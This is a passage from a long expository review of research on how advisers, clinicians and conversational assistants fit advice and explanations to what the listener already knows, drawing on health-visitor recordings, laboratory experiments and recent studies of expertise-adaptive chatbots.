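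Mothers responded to advice in three main ways. Suppose a health visitor recommends keeping the baby's room at a steady temperature. A mother who says "Oh, right" treats the advice as news and accepts it. One who says only "Mm" acknowledges it without showing that it was new or that she will follow it. One who says "Yes, we've got a thermometer in there" asserts that she already knows this and is acting on it. Heritage and Sefi regarded the thermometer reply as open resistance and the bare "Mm" as passive resistance. Their reading of "Mm" is less certain, since a tired mother may say it to advice she welcomes.

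Some health visitors approached advice in steps. An invented conversation about sleep shows the sequence:

1. The health visitor asks how the nights are going.
2. The mother says that the baby won't settle after the ten o'clock feed.
3. The health visitor asks what happens then and what she has tried.
4. The mother says that she has dimmed the lights and fed him for longer.
5. The health visitor suggests something else.

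By the fifth step, the mother has said there is a problem, and the visitor knows which suggestions to leave out. Mothers were more receptive to advice given this way. But the mothers who described a problem were also the ones who had one, so they may have welcomed the advice because they needed it, regardless of how the visitor led up to it. Recordings can't show which explanation is right. Midwives in Japan do something similar before they teach women how to look after themselves at home. *Giving instruction on self-care during midwifery consultations in Japan* describes how they make sure the woman is ready, unpack the instruction, and then relate it to her daily life.

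Interviews give some support to the idea that a professional's manner matters. In *First-time mothers and their health visitors* (Cameron, 1994), fifteen health visitors each recorded routine visits to three first-time mothers, and the mothers and health visitors then answered questions about the visits. The mothers much preferred a non-authoritarian approach. They also put a good relationship first, while the health visitors thought they could do their work without one. The health visitors had volunteered, so their visits may have gone better than most.

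An assistant can sometimes go straight to the fifth step, because users often describe the problem and what they have tried in their first message. Someone who writes "he won't settle after the late feed, and I've tried dimming the lights" has already done the mother's part. An assistant whose first suggestion is to dim the lights has ignored that information. Questions that ask for confirmation also help, because they show what the user currently believes. The assistant can confirm or correct that belief first, then explain only as much as the correction needs.

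### When people do ask for advice

The figure of 10% does not hold everywhere. Ranzani recorded 23 routine check-ups of babies in two Italian clinics and found 145 instances of advice. Parents had asked for the advice in 78 of them (54%). Zayts and Schnurr recorded 100 consultations about Down syndrome screening in a Hong Kong hospital, and mothers explicitly asked for the doctor's advice in a third of them. One told the doctor she didn't know which option was best for her.

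Ranzani suggests that the subject makes the difference. A mother loses no standing by not understanding a screening test, but she may feel that she ought to know how to feed her own baby. This can't explain the Italian figure, because those parents were asking about everyday care as well. But they tended to show that they already knew something about the matter, while still deferring to the paediatrician. Ranzani also counted as advice any opinion, permission or confirmation that a parent asked for, and parents who bring a baby to a clinic have more reason to arrive with questions than parents visited at home. The studies were more than thirty years apart, and Ranzani thinks the relationship between parents and professionals may have changed.

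If fear of judgement holds people back, users may ask an assistant more freely, since it has no official power over how they bring up a child. But advice can sting even when the adviser has no such power. In *Managing the Moral Implications of Advice in Informal Interaction*, Shaw and Hepburn studied telephone calls between mothers and their young adult daughters, and found that being advised implies that one knows less than the adviser and may even be at fault. A user who asks how to word an apology and receives a paragraph on respecting other people's feelings might well hear that implication.

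### "I know", and advice that does not end

People can resist advice by saying "I know". Mikesell, Bolden and colleagues (2017), in *At the Intersection of Epistemics and Action*, examined this response in American and British English. Advice and corrections presume that the listener doesn't know something. Replying "I know" accepts the grounds for what the speaker said but resists it as unnecessary. A mother who is told that babies get cold easily and says "I know" agrees that they do but objects to being told. After some opinions, "I know" is friendly. If one person says that a film was far too long, the other can say "I know" to show that they had independently reached the same view.

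A user's "I know" can therefore be a sign that the assistant misjudged what the user needed, even if everything it said was true. The sensible reply is to move on, because apologizing and then giving a shorter version of the same explanation would repeat the mistake. But a user can sincerely say "I know" and be wrong, and the assistant will find out only if the user later says something that depends on the point.

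Resistance can also make advice longer. Heritage and Lindström (2012), in *Advice giving*, returned to the health visitors and described the problems that both sides can have in ending advice. They cite evidence that much of this advice may cause tension between mother and nurse. The two problems could make each other worse. A health visitor who hears only "mm" can't tell whether the mother has accepted the advice, so she may rephrase it or add a reason. The mother has then heard the advice twice and has even less reason to treat it as news.

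In typed chat, a user can't prompt the assistant to keep explaining by saying a lukewarm "mm" in the middle of an answer. The assistant can still over-explain by writing an explanation, a restatement and an example in one go, as if answering doubts the user never expressed. When a user types "ok" between answers, it is about as informative as the mother's "mm". Elaborating on the last point is a poor response, since the user may have finished with that point and be about to ask the next question.

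### Asking before telling

Douglas Maynard studied clinicians telling parents about a child's developmental disability. He noticed that the clinicians often first asked the parents how they saw the child, then delivered the diagnosis in terms that built on the answer. He called this pattern the *perspective-display series*.

In one of Maynard's cases, a doctor asks a mother what she sees as her son's difficulty. She says that he doesn't understand everything and that his speech is hard to follow. The doctor replies that the clinic basically agrees with her, in that his main problem does involve language. The diagnosis goes further than anything the mother said, but the doctor has presented it as support for her observation, so she would find it hard to reject the diagnosis without taking back what she said. Maynard (1991), in *Interaction and asymmetry in clinical discourse*, wrote that this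 series of turns can promote understanding and "the appearance of agreement". The agreement may be only apparent because a parent may go along with a diagnosis that was presented as a confirmation and still not accept it.

Clinicians use the practice widely. Ekberg, Parry and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating with patients and families about illness progression and end of life*, reviewed 26 studies of recorded conversations and first recommended finding out the patient's or family's perspective before offering one's own. In one oncology consultation, the clinician asked what the patient expected to happen in the future. Clinicians took such answers into account in their replies, even when they disagreed. The review combined findings about how such practices work and did not measure how patients fared afterwards. Heritage and Maynard (2006), in *Problems and Prospects in the Study of Physician-Patient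 Interaction*, cite separate research in which patients remembered and understood more, and were more committed to following advice, when doctors had drawn out their view of the illness. Those doctors did not necessarily use Maynard's three parts.

The practice is useful to an explainer because it brings out what the listener believes. If an assistant asks the student "What would you take 0.03 to mean here?" and the student answers "a 3% chance that the drug doesn't work", the assistant can start its explanation from that mistake.

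But parents know that the clinician has seen the results, so being asked for their own view can feel like a test, as when someone looking at a clock asks "What's the time?" Parents who say that they see nothing wrong are in a worse position, because the clinician then has to contradict them. Likewise, most users will assume that an assistant knows what a p-value is, and our statistician would have good reason to be annoyed at having to define one before getting an answer.

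The assistant can reduce this risk by asking about things the user knows and it does not. "What are you trying to decide?" is a genuine question to the nurse, who is the authority on the ward, and the answer ("whether to switch dressings") shapes the explanation more than a definition would. Even genuine questions lose their value if they come from a fixed list. *Learning and expertise in support for parents of children at risk* cites evidence from home visits that scripted screening questions can make it hard to follow what matters to parents. An assistant that opened every conversation by asking for the user's job, purpose and level of knowledge would probably have the same trouble, and would delay the many people who only wanted a number.

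### Warnings that nobody asks for

These studies suggest that assistants should use what the person has already said about the problem, ask only if the answer would change the explanation, build on the reply, and offer anything further instead of imposing it. This rule is hard to apply when someone needs information they would never request.

Suppose a user with flu asks how often an adult can take paracetamol, and the assistant gives the usual interval and the daily limit. Many cold and flu remedies also contain paracetamol, and a person who takes both can damage their liver without exceeding the limit on either packet. If the assistant ends with "Would you like to know about combining it with other medicines?", a user who thinks of their flu remedy as a hot lemon drink may say no. Unlike Molly, who could sensibly turn down the oatcakes once she knew about them, this user would be turning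 down the warning without knowing what it was.

Waiting for the user to ask is no safer. In a study of 800 visits to a children's hospital in Los Angeles, which Heritage and Maynard describe, a quarter of the parents said they had not mentioned their greatest concern, because they had no opportunity or encouragement. Nearly a fifth left without a clear statement of what was wrong with their child. The user with flu isn't worried, and so has even less reason to speak up than parents who knew what worried them.

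The health visitor recordings also don't show that unrequested advice fails, because Heritage and Sefi could hear how mothers received it but not what the mothers did afterwards. A mother who bristled and said she already had a thermometer may have checked it that evening. If the advice concerns a serious danger, an adviser may reasonably accept some irritation for a small chance of preventing harm.

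So the assistant should state this warning outright and only offer to explain it. One sentence is enough: "If you're also taking a cold or flu remedy, check that it doesn't contain paracetamol, because the doses add up." It belongs in the first answer, since the user may not send another message. The "if" lets the user judge whether the warning applies, and avoids suggesting that they have done anything foolish. Ekberg and colleagues describe similar ways that clinicians raise matters patients have not brought up, including hypothetical scenarios and general statements. They also describe a danger in being too indirect. When clinicians said that a treatment had done all it could and then turned to what else was possible, the conversation tended to stay on active treatment instead of moving to palliative care.

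An assistant can't treat every possible problem like this, or its answers will fill up with cautions that people learn to skip. An unrequested warning is most justified when the harm would be serious or hard to undo and the user has given no sign of knowing about it. The nurse's question about the p-value is a milder example. A sentence saying that 0.03 does not show how many more wounds healed would take the statistician a few seconds to read, and it could stop the nurse from changing a ward's dressings for a trivial benefit. A paragraph on the history of significance testing has no similar justification, so the assistant can leave it out unless someone asks.

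Repeating a warning the user has already acknowledged brings back the problem of advice that doesn't end. If the user with flu replies "I know, I'm not taking anything else", the assistant should drop the subject. But if the user says only "I know" and then asks whether to have the hot lemon drink now or at bedtime, the assistant should tell them to check the packet for paracetamol first.

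## Experiments on how people judge and fit what others know

Unlike analysts of recordings, an experimenter can decide what two people know before they start talking and then check each person's guesses about what the other knows.

### Experts and novices in New York

In 1987 the psychologists Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark published *References in conversations between experts and novices*. They paired people, some of whom knew New York City and some of whom did not, and gave them pictures of its landmarks. One partner had to get the other, through talk alone, to arrange the pictures in the right order.

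Partners worked out each other's expertise almost immediately from how they referred to the landmarks. Someone who knows the city will tend to say "the Citicorp building", while a stranger describes what is in the picture, such as a tower with a slanted top. A partner who replies "Is that the one with the slanted top?" also shows that the name was not enough. Experts adjusted their names and descriptions accordingly, and they taught novices the names as they went. Once a novice had connected the name with the slanted top, the expert could use the name alone the next time.

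Pairs get faster at this with practice. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, followed one pair who needed 54 words and six turns to identify an abstract figure the first time, 11 words by the third round, and four by the sixth. Isaacs and Clark found the same kind of gain. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) explained it as an attempt to keep the partners' *joint* effort low. The speaker tries a simple phrase, and the pair repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. This fits the minimization that Sacks and Schegloff described, and explains why a short first attempt can be a bad idea in typed chat, where each extra turn takes more effort.

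The phrases that partners settle on can also help them with new material. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) studied 302 people who worked in pairs to describe abstract shapes. After talking, partners' labels for shapes they had never discussed had become more similar. An assistant that has explained the p-value to the nurse as "how surprising this would be if the dressing did nothing" could therefore reuse that wording when she asks about a second test.

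### What the listener must already have

A name works only if the listener can connect it to something in memory. Clark and Haviland (1977) built a theory of understanding on this requirement in *Comprehension and the Given-New Contract*. They argued that statements combine *given* information, which the speaker believes the listener already knows, with *new* information, which the speaker believes the listener doesn't. In "It was Percival who piqued the professor", the given part is that somebody piqued the professor, and the new part is that Percival did it. The *given-new contract* is the unspoken agreement that speakers will sort information this way and listeners will interpret it accordingly.

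On this theory, a listener first separates the given part from the new part, then searches memory for a fact that matches the given part, called the *antecedent*, and attaches the new part to it. If the search fails, the listener may be able to recover in one of three ways, all of which take extra effort. The first is to infer what is missing, which Clark and Haviland called *bridging*. In their example, "John is a Democrat. Bill is honest too," the word "too" implies that someone else is honest, so the listener infers that the speaker thinks Democrats are honest. The second is to add the missing fact, as readers do when a story opens with "The old woman died." The third, which sometimes works when the speaker has put the given and new parts the wrong way round, is to swap them.

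Bridging is risky in an explanation because readers can infer the wrong connection without noticing. Suppose an assistant tells the nurse, "The p-value was 0.03. The large effect surprised the researchers." The second sentence treats a large effect as given. If she has read nothing about the effect's size, she may conclude that a p-value of 0.03 means a large effect. She would have no reason to ask a question, because the passage made sense to her.

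The statistician has the opposite problem, because the assistant presents the definition of a p-value as new information when the statistician already knows it. Clark and Haviland treated their contract as part of the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperation, in which speakers should give as much information as the occasion requires and no more. A reader who assumes that the assistant is cooperating will look for a reason for the extra information, and the obvious one is that the assistant takes them for a beginner. The same theory therefore covers both explaining too little and explaining too much. But it is a theory of sentences, so it doesn't settle how much of a subject someone needs.

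### How much a few words reveal

In New York, knowing one name suggested that a person would know others. *What's in a Name?* (Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus, 2016) tested this inference with a game about invented monsters. Players always reached some levels before others, so a player who could name a late monster had probably learned the earlier ones. Two students studied the game for three weeks until they knew every name, and 32 others played as novices. The experts used their partners' choice of words to estimate more accurately what those partners knew. That result rests on only two experts, and people learn few real subjects in such a fixed order. For example, someone can pick up "likelihood ratio" from a medical paper without having learned what a p-value is.

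Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus described such inferences in Bayesian terms, in which a person starts with a prior estimate and revises it with each piece of evidence. An assistant could do the same. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people who ask about p-values are statisticians, and that half of the statisticians use the word "unadjusted" but only 2% of the others do. Then 100 statisticians and 16 other people use it, so someone who writes "unadjusted" has an 86% chance of being a statistician. The absence of the word is much weaker evidence, lowering the chance from 20% to 11%.

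People's writing contains clues to how much they know. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, had 100 people describe pictures from subjects such as basketball and classic rock, then answer multiple-choice questions on the same subjects. The descriptions had a median length of seven words. People who got more than 90% of the questions right made an average of 1.68 specific statements, such as naming the author in a photograph, compared with 0.55 for people who got fewer than half right. There was no evidence that people who knew more also wrote more. An assistant should therefore pay more attention to specific detail than to the length of a message. But the researchers had told these writers to show any specific knowledge they had, and a user with a question has no reason to do that.

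### Assuming that others know what you know

Sometimes a speaker has no clues about what a listener knows and has to guess. In 1992 Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss asked people to estimate how many others could identify various public figures and everyday objects. The estimates were fairly accurate but biased towards what the estimator knew, so people who recognised a face tended to overestimate how many others would. Fussell and Krauss had less firm evidence that speakers used these estimates when describing things. In *I Know What You Know*, Lau, Chiu and Hong modified the method and reported more definitive evidence that they do.

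In a 1999 review of such studies, Raymond Nickerson argued that people generally use their own knowledge as a first model of what someone else knows, then correct it as they learn about that person, often by too little. This bias is called the *curse of knowledge*. Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus pointed out that people mostly talk to others who resemble them, so their own knowledge is a sensible first estimate. This reasoning doesn't carry over to AI assistants, because a language model can produce a graduate-level account of almost any subject, and that ability is no guide to what the person asking knows.

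Boaz Keysar and colleagues argued that people often fail to use what they know about another person's point of view, even when it is obvious. In a 2003 experiment, participants hid a roll of tape in a bag, so they knew their partner couldn't see it. When the partner asked them to move "the tape", meaning a cassette in plain sight, participants often looked at the bag, and some tried to move it. Kutlak, van Deemter and Mellish (2016), in *Production of Referring Expressions for an Unknown Audience*, repeat a comparison from this side of the debate, which likens the ability to reason about other minds to a fancy espresso machine that its owner seldom uses.

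Speakers seemed to have the same weakness. In a 2007 study by Wu and Keysar, people learned some names for unfamiliar shapes with a partner and others alone. Speakers who shared most of the names with their partner also used more of the names that the partner had never learned. Wu and Keysar concluded that speakers relied on a rough sense of how much knowledge they shared and did not keep track of whether their partner knew each name.

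Heller and colleagues repeated the study in 2012 and came to a different conclusion. As Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus report, speakers who used a name their partner didn't know almost always added a description, which they had usually planned from the start. The partner could find the shape from the description alone. Heller and colleagues suggested that the speakers were teaching the names for later use. But when Gorman and colleagues told speakers that each item would appear only once, which made teaching pointless, they combined names and descriptions even more often. The speakers' doubt about what their partner knew seems to explain the added descriptions better.

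Heller's result weakens Keysar's case about speakers, though not the experiment with the tape. It also suggests that assistants can put a term and a short description in one message, as in "The p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if the dressing makes no difference) is 0.03." The student doesn't have to ask what the term means, and the statistician can skip the description. This works only for ideas that can be explained in a phrase.

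Gorman and colleagues also compared ways of finding out what a partner knows. Some speakers had learned the names together with their partner, while others had only been told which names the partner had learned. Those who had learned together were far better at avoiding unexplained names that the partner didn't know. For an assistant, earlier turns in the conversation resemble learning together, and a stored note that the user is a statistician resembles being told. The comparison is loose, because the researchers attributed the difference to the way human memory links people to shared events, whereas software can retrieve both kinds of record equally easily. The result therefore adds only a little to the case for trusting the current conversation over a stored note.

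### Several listeners at once

An assistant that can't tell whether a nurse, a student or a statistician is asking is a little like a speaker addressing all three at once. Si On Yoon and Sarah Brown-Schmidt studied speakers in that position in *Audience Design in Multiparty Conversation* (2019). Earlier research had found that people addressing two listeners *aim low*, fitting their words to the one who knows less. Yoon and Brown-Schmidt found that speakers could track what as many as four partners knew. When speakers addressed three or four partners at once, they went by the group's combined knowledge instead of aiming low.

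This compromise makes sense for a speaker, because everyone in the group hears the same words. An assistant usually has only one reader, so an answer pitched halfway between the student and the statistician may suit neither, and no one else benefits from the parts this reader didn't need. Assuming the reader knows too little also does less harm in writing than in speech, provided that the basic material is short and easy to skip.

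Kutlak and colleagues wrote a program that describes famous people to unknown readers. It explicitly estimates how likely readers are to know a fact, and also weighs how well the fact singles the person out and how many facts are enough. For Stephen King, "writes horror novels" is widely known but fits many authors, while his place of birth narrows the field but few readers know it. Readers identified more people from this program's descriptions than from those of an older algorithm that does not estimate what readers know. However, the program only had to find recognisable facts and did not have to explain anything.

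### When guidance gets in the way

These experiments end when the listener picks the right picture or person. Educational psychologists test what people have learned, and have found that help for beginners can hold back people who know more, which they call the *expertise reversal effect*. A typical study compares students who read a *worked example*, which shows every step of a solution, with students who solve the problem themselves. Beginners tend to learn more from the worked example. More advanced students already have a method, so they have to check each step against it, which takes up attention and teaches them little.

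A 2025 meta-analysis by Leonard Tetzlaff and colleagues, *A cornerstone of adaptivity*, combined about 60 experiments with nearly 6,000 learners. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more assistance, by about half a standard deviation, which would lift an average beginner above roughly 69% of the beginners who got less help. Learners with more prior knowledge did better with less assistance, by a little over 0.4 standard deviations. Because the two effects are close in size, explaining everything to everyone doesn't remove an assistant's need to judge what a user knows.

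But these figures don't show that one unnecessary definition harms a statistician. The people such studies call experts are often students who know somewhat more than their classmates, and the guidance may fill a whole lesson. Learners in an experiment also usually have to work through the material, while a user can skip a paragraph. The finding applies most directly to long tutorials, and the learning scores are the way to check whether it holds for explanations by AI.

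### What the laboratory changes

The experiments support the main point from the recordings, that people fit what they say to what a listener knows and can do it within a few turns. But when experimenters check speakers' guesses systematically, they find regular errors in one direction, which skilful moments such as John's repaired sentence at dinner can obscure. Speakers cope partly because a puzzled listener can ask. An assistant doesn't have this protection when it writes a page and the user closes the window without replying.

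The naming experiments are relevant to the dispute between Heritage and his critics. They show that people can keep track of quite small differences in knowledge, but not that they always do, because the tasks made those differences matter on every turn.

Laboratory tasks also remove much of what made the health visitors' work difficult. Each picture has one right answer, and both partners know when they have found it. A participant who doesn't recognise a building has no reason to feel ashamed, and nobody is judging them as a parent. Participants also have to stay until the task is finished. A person with a real question may not know what a good answer would look like, may prefer not to admit confusion, and can leave at any time.

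### "Something else" and "anything else"

A trial tested one finding about wording in real consultations, where patients had something at stake. Patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit, according to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, but an opening question such as "What can I do for you today?" often brings out only one. Doctors can ask whether there is anything else, but "any" belongs mostly in negative sentences ("I don't have any pain") and "some" in positive ones ("I have some pain"), so a question with "any" leans towards "no".

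Heritage and colleagues compared two wordings of a doctor's question in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007). They studied 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a Pennsylvania town, and 224 patients with an acute problem. Before the visit, patients listed what they wanted to discuss. Each doctor first saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned each doctor one wording to use with later patients, once they had described their main problem. Half the doctors asked, "Is there something else you want to address in the visit today?" The others asked the same question with "anything" instead of "something".

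In the ordinary visits, 37% of the patients with more than one concern left without dealing with one that mattered. The "something" wording multiplied the odds of this by 0.154. The odds are the number of patients who left with such a concern divided by the number who didn't, so 37% means odds of 37 to 63, or 0.59. Multiplying by 0.154 gives 0.09, a rate of about 8%. The question therefore eliminated 78% of the unmet concerns, and visits did not get longer.

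The researchers could not distinguish the effect of "anything" from that of not asking (p = 0.122), but with so few doctors, the question may still have helped. The patients' answers are better evidence that the wording mattered, because they allow a direct comparison of the two questions. Among patients with more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something" and 53% to "anything". The 78% figure applies to visits where doctors asked the question, so a clinic whose doctors often forgot would gain less.

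A British study did not find the same difference. Leydon, Stuart and colleagues (2018), in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, recorded 21 general practitioners with 320 patients. They randomly assigned the doctors to ask about "some other concerns", to ask about "any other concerns", or to carry on as usual. Patients discussed a similar number of concerns in all three groups. But only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers said they had left out something they had planned to raise, so neither wording could have helped much. In the recordings without a scripted question, about half of the patients brought up further concerns unprompted.

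Leydon and colleagues suggested that the timing of the question may matter more than the wording. Their results don't establish this either, since patients whose doctors asked late or not at all raised about as many concerns. The study was also designed to test whether a larger trial would be practical, and it reported only descriptive statistics. The American result is still evidence that one word *can* matter, but perhaps only when people are holding something back.

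The wording also affects which concerns people mention. Robinson and Heritage (2016), in *How patients understand physicians’ solicitations of additional concerns*, examined 144 videotaped visits and found that such questions steer patients away from problems a doctor has already diagnosed, including much of their long-term care. A student who hears "Is there something else?" might similarly take it as an invitation to change the subject rather than return to the part they didn't follow. "Is there some part of that you'd like to go over again?" would avoid this, although nobody in these trials tested it.

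Developers could easily change an assistant's "anything" to "something", but they shouldn't expect a 78% improvement. A patient who stays silent may have to book another appointment, while a user can type another question a minute later. The American trial also counted concerns that patients had written down beforehand, and neither question changed how often patients raised concerns they hadn't written down. Better wording may therefore help a student who already has a second question in mind, but not a user who doesn't know what there is to ask.

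## Assistants built to track what the user knows

An assistant that fits an explanation to its reader needs some estimate of what the reader knows, whereas a doctor can ask about "something else" without knowing anything about the patient. Researchers at IBM built assistants that answer briefly and learn what the user knows from follow-up questions. A South Korean group has a language model guess each user's level from their wording and typing, and two researchers in Illinois let users set the level themselves.

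### A short answer that the user can expand

Robert Moore, a sociologist trained in conversation analysis, led IBM's work on applying the field to chatbots. *A natural conversation framework for conversational UX design* (Moore, 2018) set out the Natural Conversation Framework, a library of patterns for chatbot designers. The framework draws on Schegloff's account of how people expand sequences and has since grown to more than 120 patterns.

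Chatbots at the time matched each message to a request on a fixed list and returned a reply that a designer had written, so the designer had to decide in advance how much to explain to everybody. Moore's solution, a form of minimization, was to write a short first answer and then separate replies for the ways a user might ask for more.

In an example from *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026), a user asks how an index fund differs from a mutual fund, and the assistant answers in one sentence that index funds are passively managed while most other mutual funds are actively managed. The user then makes a *definition request*: "What does passively managed mean?" The user could also have made a *paraphrase request* ("What do you mean?") to get the answer in different words, or an *example request* ("Like what?") to get a concrete case. The assistant doesn't have to estimate anyone's knowledge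 beforehand, because an investor who knows the terms can move on after one sentence and a beginner can point to the words that caused the trouble, as Ana did when she asked Ben "The what?"

Users have to know that they can do this. In TechTarget's *Tackling the 'ask me anything' challenge of a conversational interface*, Moore listed six things a user should always be able to do: ask what the system can do, have it repeat itself, ask what it means, close a topic with "OK" or "Thanks", abandon one with "Never mind", and say goodbye. He thought designers should teach people these actions, much as early web users had to learn about links and going back a page.

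In 2023, Moore, An and Ren also considered who leads the conversation when a chatbot ends each reply with a new topic, a practice they said was common. Users would discover more of what the chatbot could talk about, but they could no longer lead the conversation. An offer at the end of a typed reply is milder because the user can ignore it. Still, a nurse who accepts one offer after another will cover the subject in the assistant's order instead of her own.

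Much of the earlier work on repair dealt with systems that failed to understand the user. *Understanding is a Two-Way Street* (Moore, An and Marrese, 2024) covers the opposite case, in which the user has trouble with what the system said and starts the repair. This case matters more for explanations, because an assistant can interpret a question perfectly and still give an answer the student can't follow.

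Language models can now produce most of these expansions without a designer writing them in advance. In the 2026 tests, the researchers gave six small open models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scripted conversations with the last reply missing, and a separate model classified the replies they produced. When an everyday conversation called for a definition, every model gave one at least 85% of the time, and the same was true of examples. But any definition passed, even one that would not have suited the person asking.

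Stopping was harder for the models. When the scripted user closed the topic with something like "Got it", they failed about a quarter of the time, usually because they kept explaining even though their instructions asked for about one sentence. Larger models may do better.

The main weakness of this design is that it relies on users to notice when they haven't understood. A beginner who has never heard of passive management will probably ask, but a student who has misread the p-value has no reason to.

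### Keeping track of individual terms

The IBM group also built the Alma Assistant, which adjusted its first answer to the user. An, Moore, Liu and Ren described it in *Recipient Design for Conversational Agents* (2021), a poster presented at an ACM conference on conversational interfaces. The assistant chose its wording based on what users said they knew, whether they had struggled earlier, and whether they had already come across a term.

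If the nurse has asked what a null hypothesis is, an assistant of this kind could add a few words of explanation the next time the term comes up, and leave them out for the statistician. Because each estimate covers a single term, a wrong guess adds or removes only one phrase.

Some signals are more reliable than others. A question about a term is good evidence that the user didn't know it, at least when they asked. Earlier exposure to a term is much weaker evidence that the user knows it, so an assistant shouldn't stop explaining a term merely because it has appeared before.

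An assistant also needs a way to handle terms that haven't come up yet. *Personalizing Automated Conversational System Based on Predicted Level of Knowledge*, a patent by An, Ren and colleagues, describes a system that predicts whether a user knows a concept from how familiar it is to other users and how it relates to other concepts. The system gives its standard reply if the user probably knows everything that reply requires, and a different version otherwise. Players of the monster-naming game made a similar inference. This kind of inference is less reliable in subjects that people learn in no fixed order.

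A simpler approach is to copy the user's language. Spillner and Wenig (2021), in *Talk to Me on My Level*, built a chatbot that did this and tested it with 75 people, who found it less frustrating and felt their task took less work. Copying requires no judgement about what the user knows, but it can preserve an error. If the nurse asks whether there is a 3% chance that the result is "a fluke", an assistant that repeats her phrase seems to confirm her misreading.

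### Guessing the level from wording and typing

Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, had a language model make a new estimate of the user's expertise for every question, because one person's knowledge varies by topic. A chemistry student, for example, can be an expert on one question and a novice on the next. They also argued that a question's wording can mislead, because experts sometimes ask simple questions to save time and novices pick up technical terms without understanding them.

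Their system therefore also records how people type. It logs when each key goes down and comes up, then calculates the typing speed, the number of backspaces and the length and variability of the pauses for each word. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 receives these figures with the question, along with ten of the user's earlier questions, each with the user's self-rated level on a five-step scale from novice to expert.

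The instructions tell the model to work out the user's usual level from those ten questions, then normally stay within one step of it. A request for a definition usually lowers the estimate, and a question about an application or an unusual case can raise it. Hesitating over technical terms can also lower the estimate, but typing them smoothly can't raise it. Technical terms alone count for little, since a novice may have copied them from class notes.

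Typing data helped in one case where the wording was misleading. A student who rated themselves an expert wrote "Tell me everything that you know about" two methods that computers use to schedule tasks. From the text alone, the model classified this as a novice's request for an overview. When it also had data showing that the student typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections, it correctly chose "expert". Typing data can also mislead, as when another student, who considered themselves a beginner, typed a chemistry question so fluently that the model rated them "proficient" from the typing data alone.

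The system then gives the estimated level to the model that writes the answer, along with a description of what suits a reader at that level. One chemistry answer for a novice explained molecules first, then symmetry, then molecular symmetry. That would help someone new to the subject, but a chemist whom the system mistook for a novice would have to read a lot of unnecessary explanation.

#### How well did it work?

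Park and colleagues recruited 40 university students, who spent 25 minutes on each of three topics: the symmetry of molecules, task scheduling in operating systems, and the accounts of companies that own other companies. The students asked 1,270 questions and rated their own expertise before each one. For each question they saw two answers side by side, one written to match that rating and one written without it, and they didn't know which was which. Their average satisfaction rating was 4.36 out of 5 for the matched answers and 3.71 for the others.

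This result shows that students liked answers written for the level they had stated, but it didn't test the model's guesses. To test those, Park and colleagues brought back 16 of the students to rate new answers to 522 of their old questions. Answers written without a level averaged 3.59, those based on the model's guess averaged 3.98, and those based on the student's own rating averaged 4.01. The guess was therefore about as useful as asking, although 16 people are too few to rule out a small difference, and only 25 of the questions came from self-rated experts.

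With the five levels numbered 1 to 5, the model's guesses were off by an average of 0.398. Park and colleagues compare this with 1.162 for the best of four earlier methods, a reduction of 65.7%. The comparison makes the system look better than it is. About half of the questions came from self-described novices, so a program that always guessed "novice" would have been off by an average of only 0.95 and beaten all four earlier methods.

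A fairer comparison is with the same model given the ten rated questions and the text but no typing data. Its guesses were off by 0.488, so recording every keystroke reduced the error by about 18%. Most of the accuracy came from the text and the user's own earlier ratings. The guesses were less accurate when the ten examples came from other people, so users who want the full benefit must first rate themselves ten times, a task that inference is supposed to spare them.

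The laboratory conditions also made the typing data more informative, because the students used computers and could not copy and paste. Outside the laboratory, the nurse might paste a sentence from the trial, dictate her question or type it with one thumb, and any pauses would then be weak evidence of what she knows.

### Letting the user set the level

Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, let the user choose how complex an answer should be. They added a slider with five levels of complexity to a chat window. The model writes a version of each answer for every level, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. The user sees the middle version first, unless they change that default, and can move the slider to see another version, with highlights on the sentences that differ most.

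Sixteen people, mostly students and researchers in science and technology, used this chat and an ordinary one to explore topics they knew little about. Thirteen liked the flexibility of the slider, and one participant called it "a very quick and easy way" to adjust an answer. Thirteen also found the ordinary chat inconsistent, sometimes giving them too much or too little information or jargon. Seven typed the level they wanted into their follow-up messages, four of them before they had seen the slider. This is fairly good evidence that people want such control, because they asked for it when the interface didn't offer it.

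All 16 participants said a simpler version should have less jargon, 13 said less information and 12 said less text. But ten wanted the levels to be more distinct, and six could hardly tell some neighbouring levels apart, so a user who moves the slider may get almost the same answer.

Panigrahi and August then checked whether models could produce five properly graded versions of an answer. They had the models rewrite expert answers to 98 scientific questions at each level. They measured jargon as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words, information as the number of separate facts, and length in characters.

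Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra time to reason did best on jargon, increasing it at every step for 46% of the questions. It increased the number of facts at every step for 33%, and all three measures for 17%. GPT-5.1 increased jargon at every step for only 5%. Every model was much better at making the answers longer.

The 46% figure is better than it looks, because one wrong step out of four counts as a failure. A model that moved up or down at random would succeed about 6% of the time. The best model increased the jargon between the two simplest levels for 99% of the questions, and between the two most complex levels for 77%. The labels also made the task harder, since a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher don't need very different vocabularies. When the labels ran from "child" to "expert", the same model got the jargon right at every step for 80% of the questions. The tests ran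 between November 2025 and January 2026, so current models may do better.

Longer answers can also be easier to understand. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was meant to write a more complex version of a passage but explained the term "meta-reason" in plain words. The passage got longer, but it had less jargon and fewer facts. An assistant that just shortened its answers for beginners would leave out such explanations.

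Users also can't use a complexity slider to indicate what they want to find out. The nurse might move it to the lowest position and get a clear account of test statistics when she needs the number of wounds that healed. ExPerT's levels have the same limitation. An assistant can learn more from a request for a definition or a question such as "Is that a big difference?", because it identifies what was missing.

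### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

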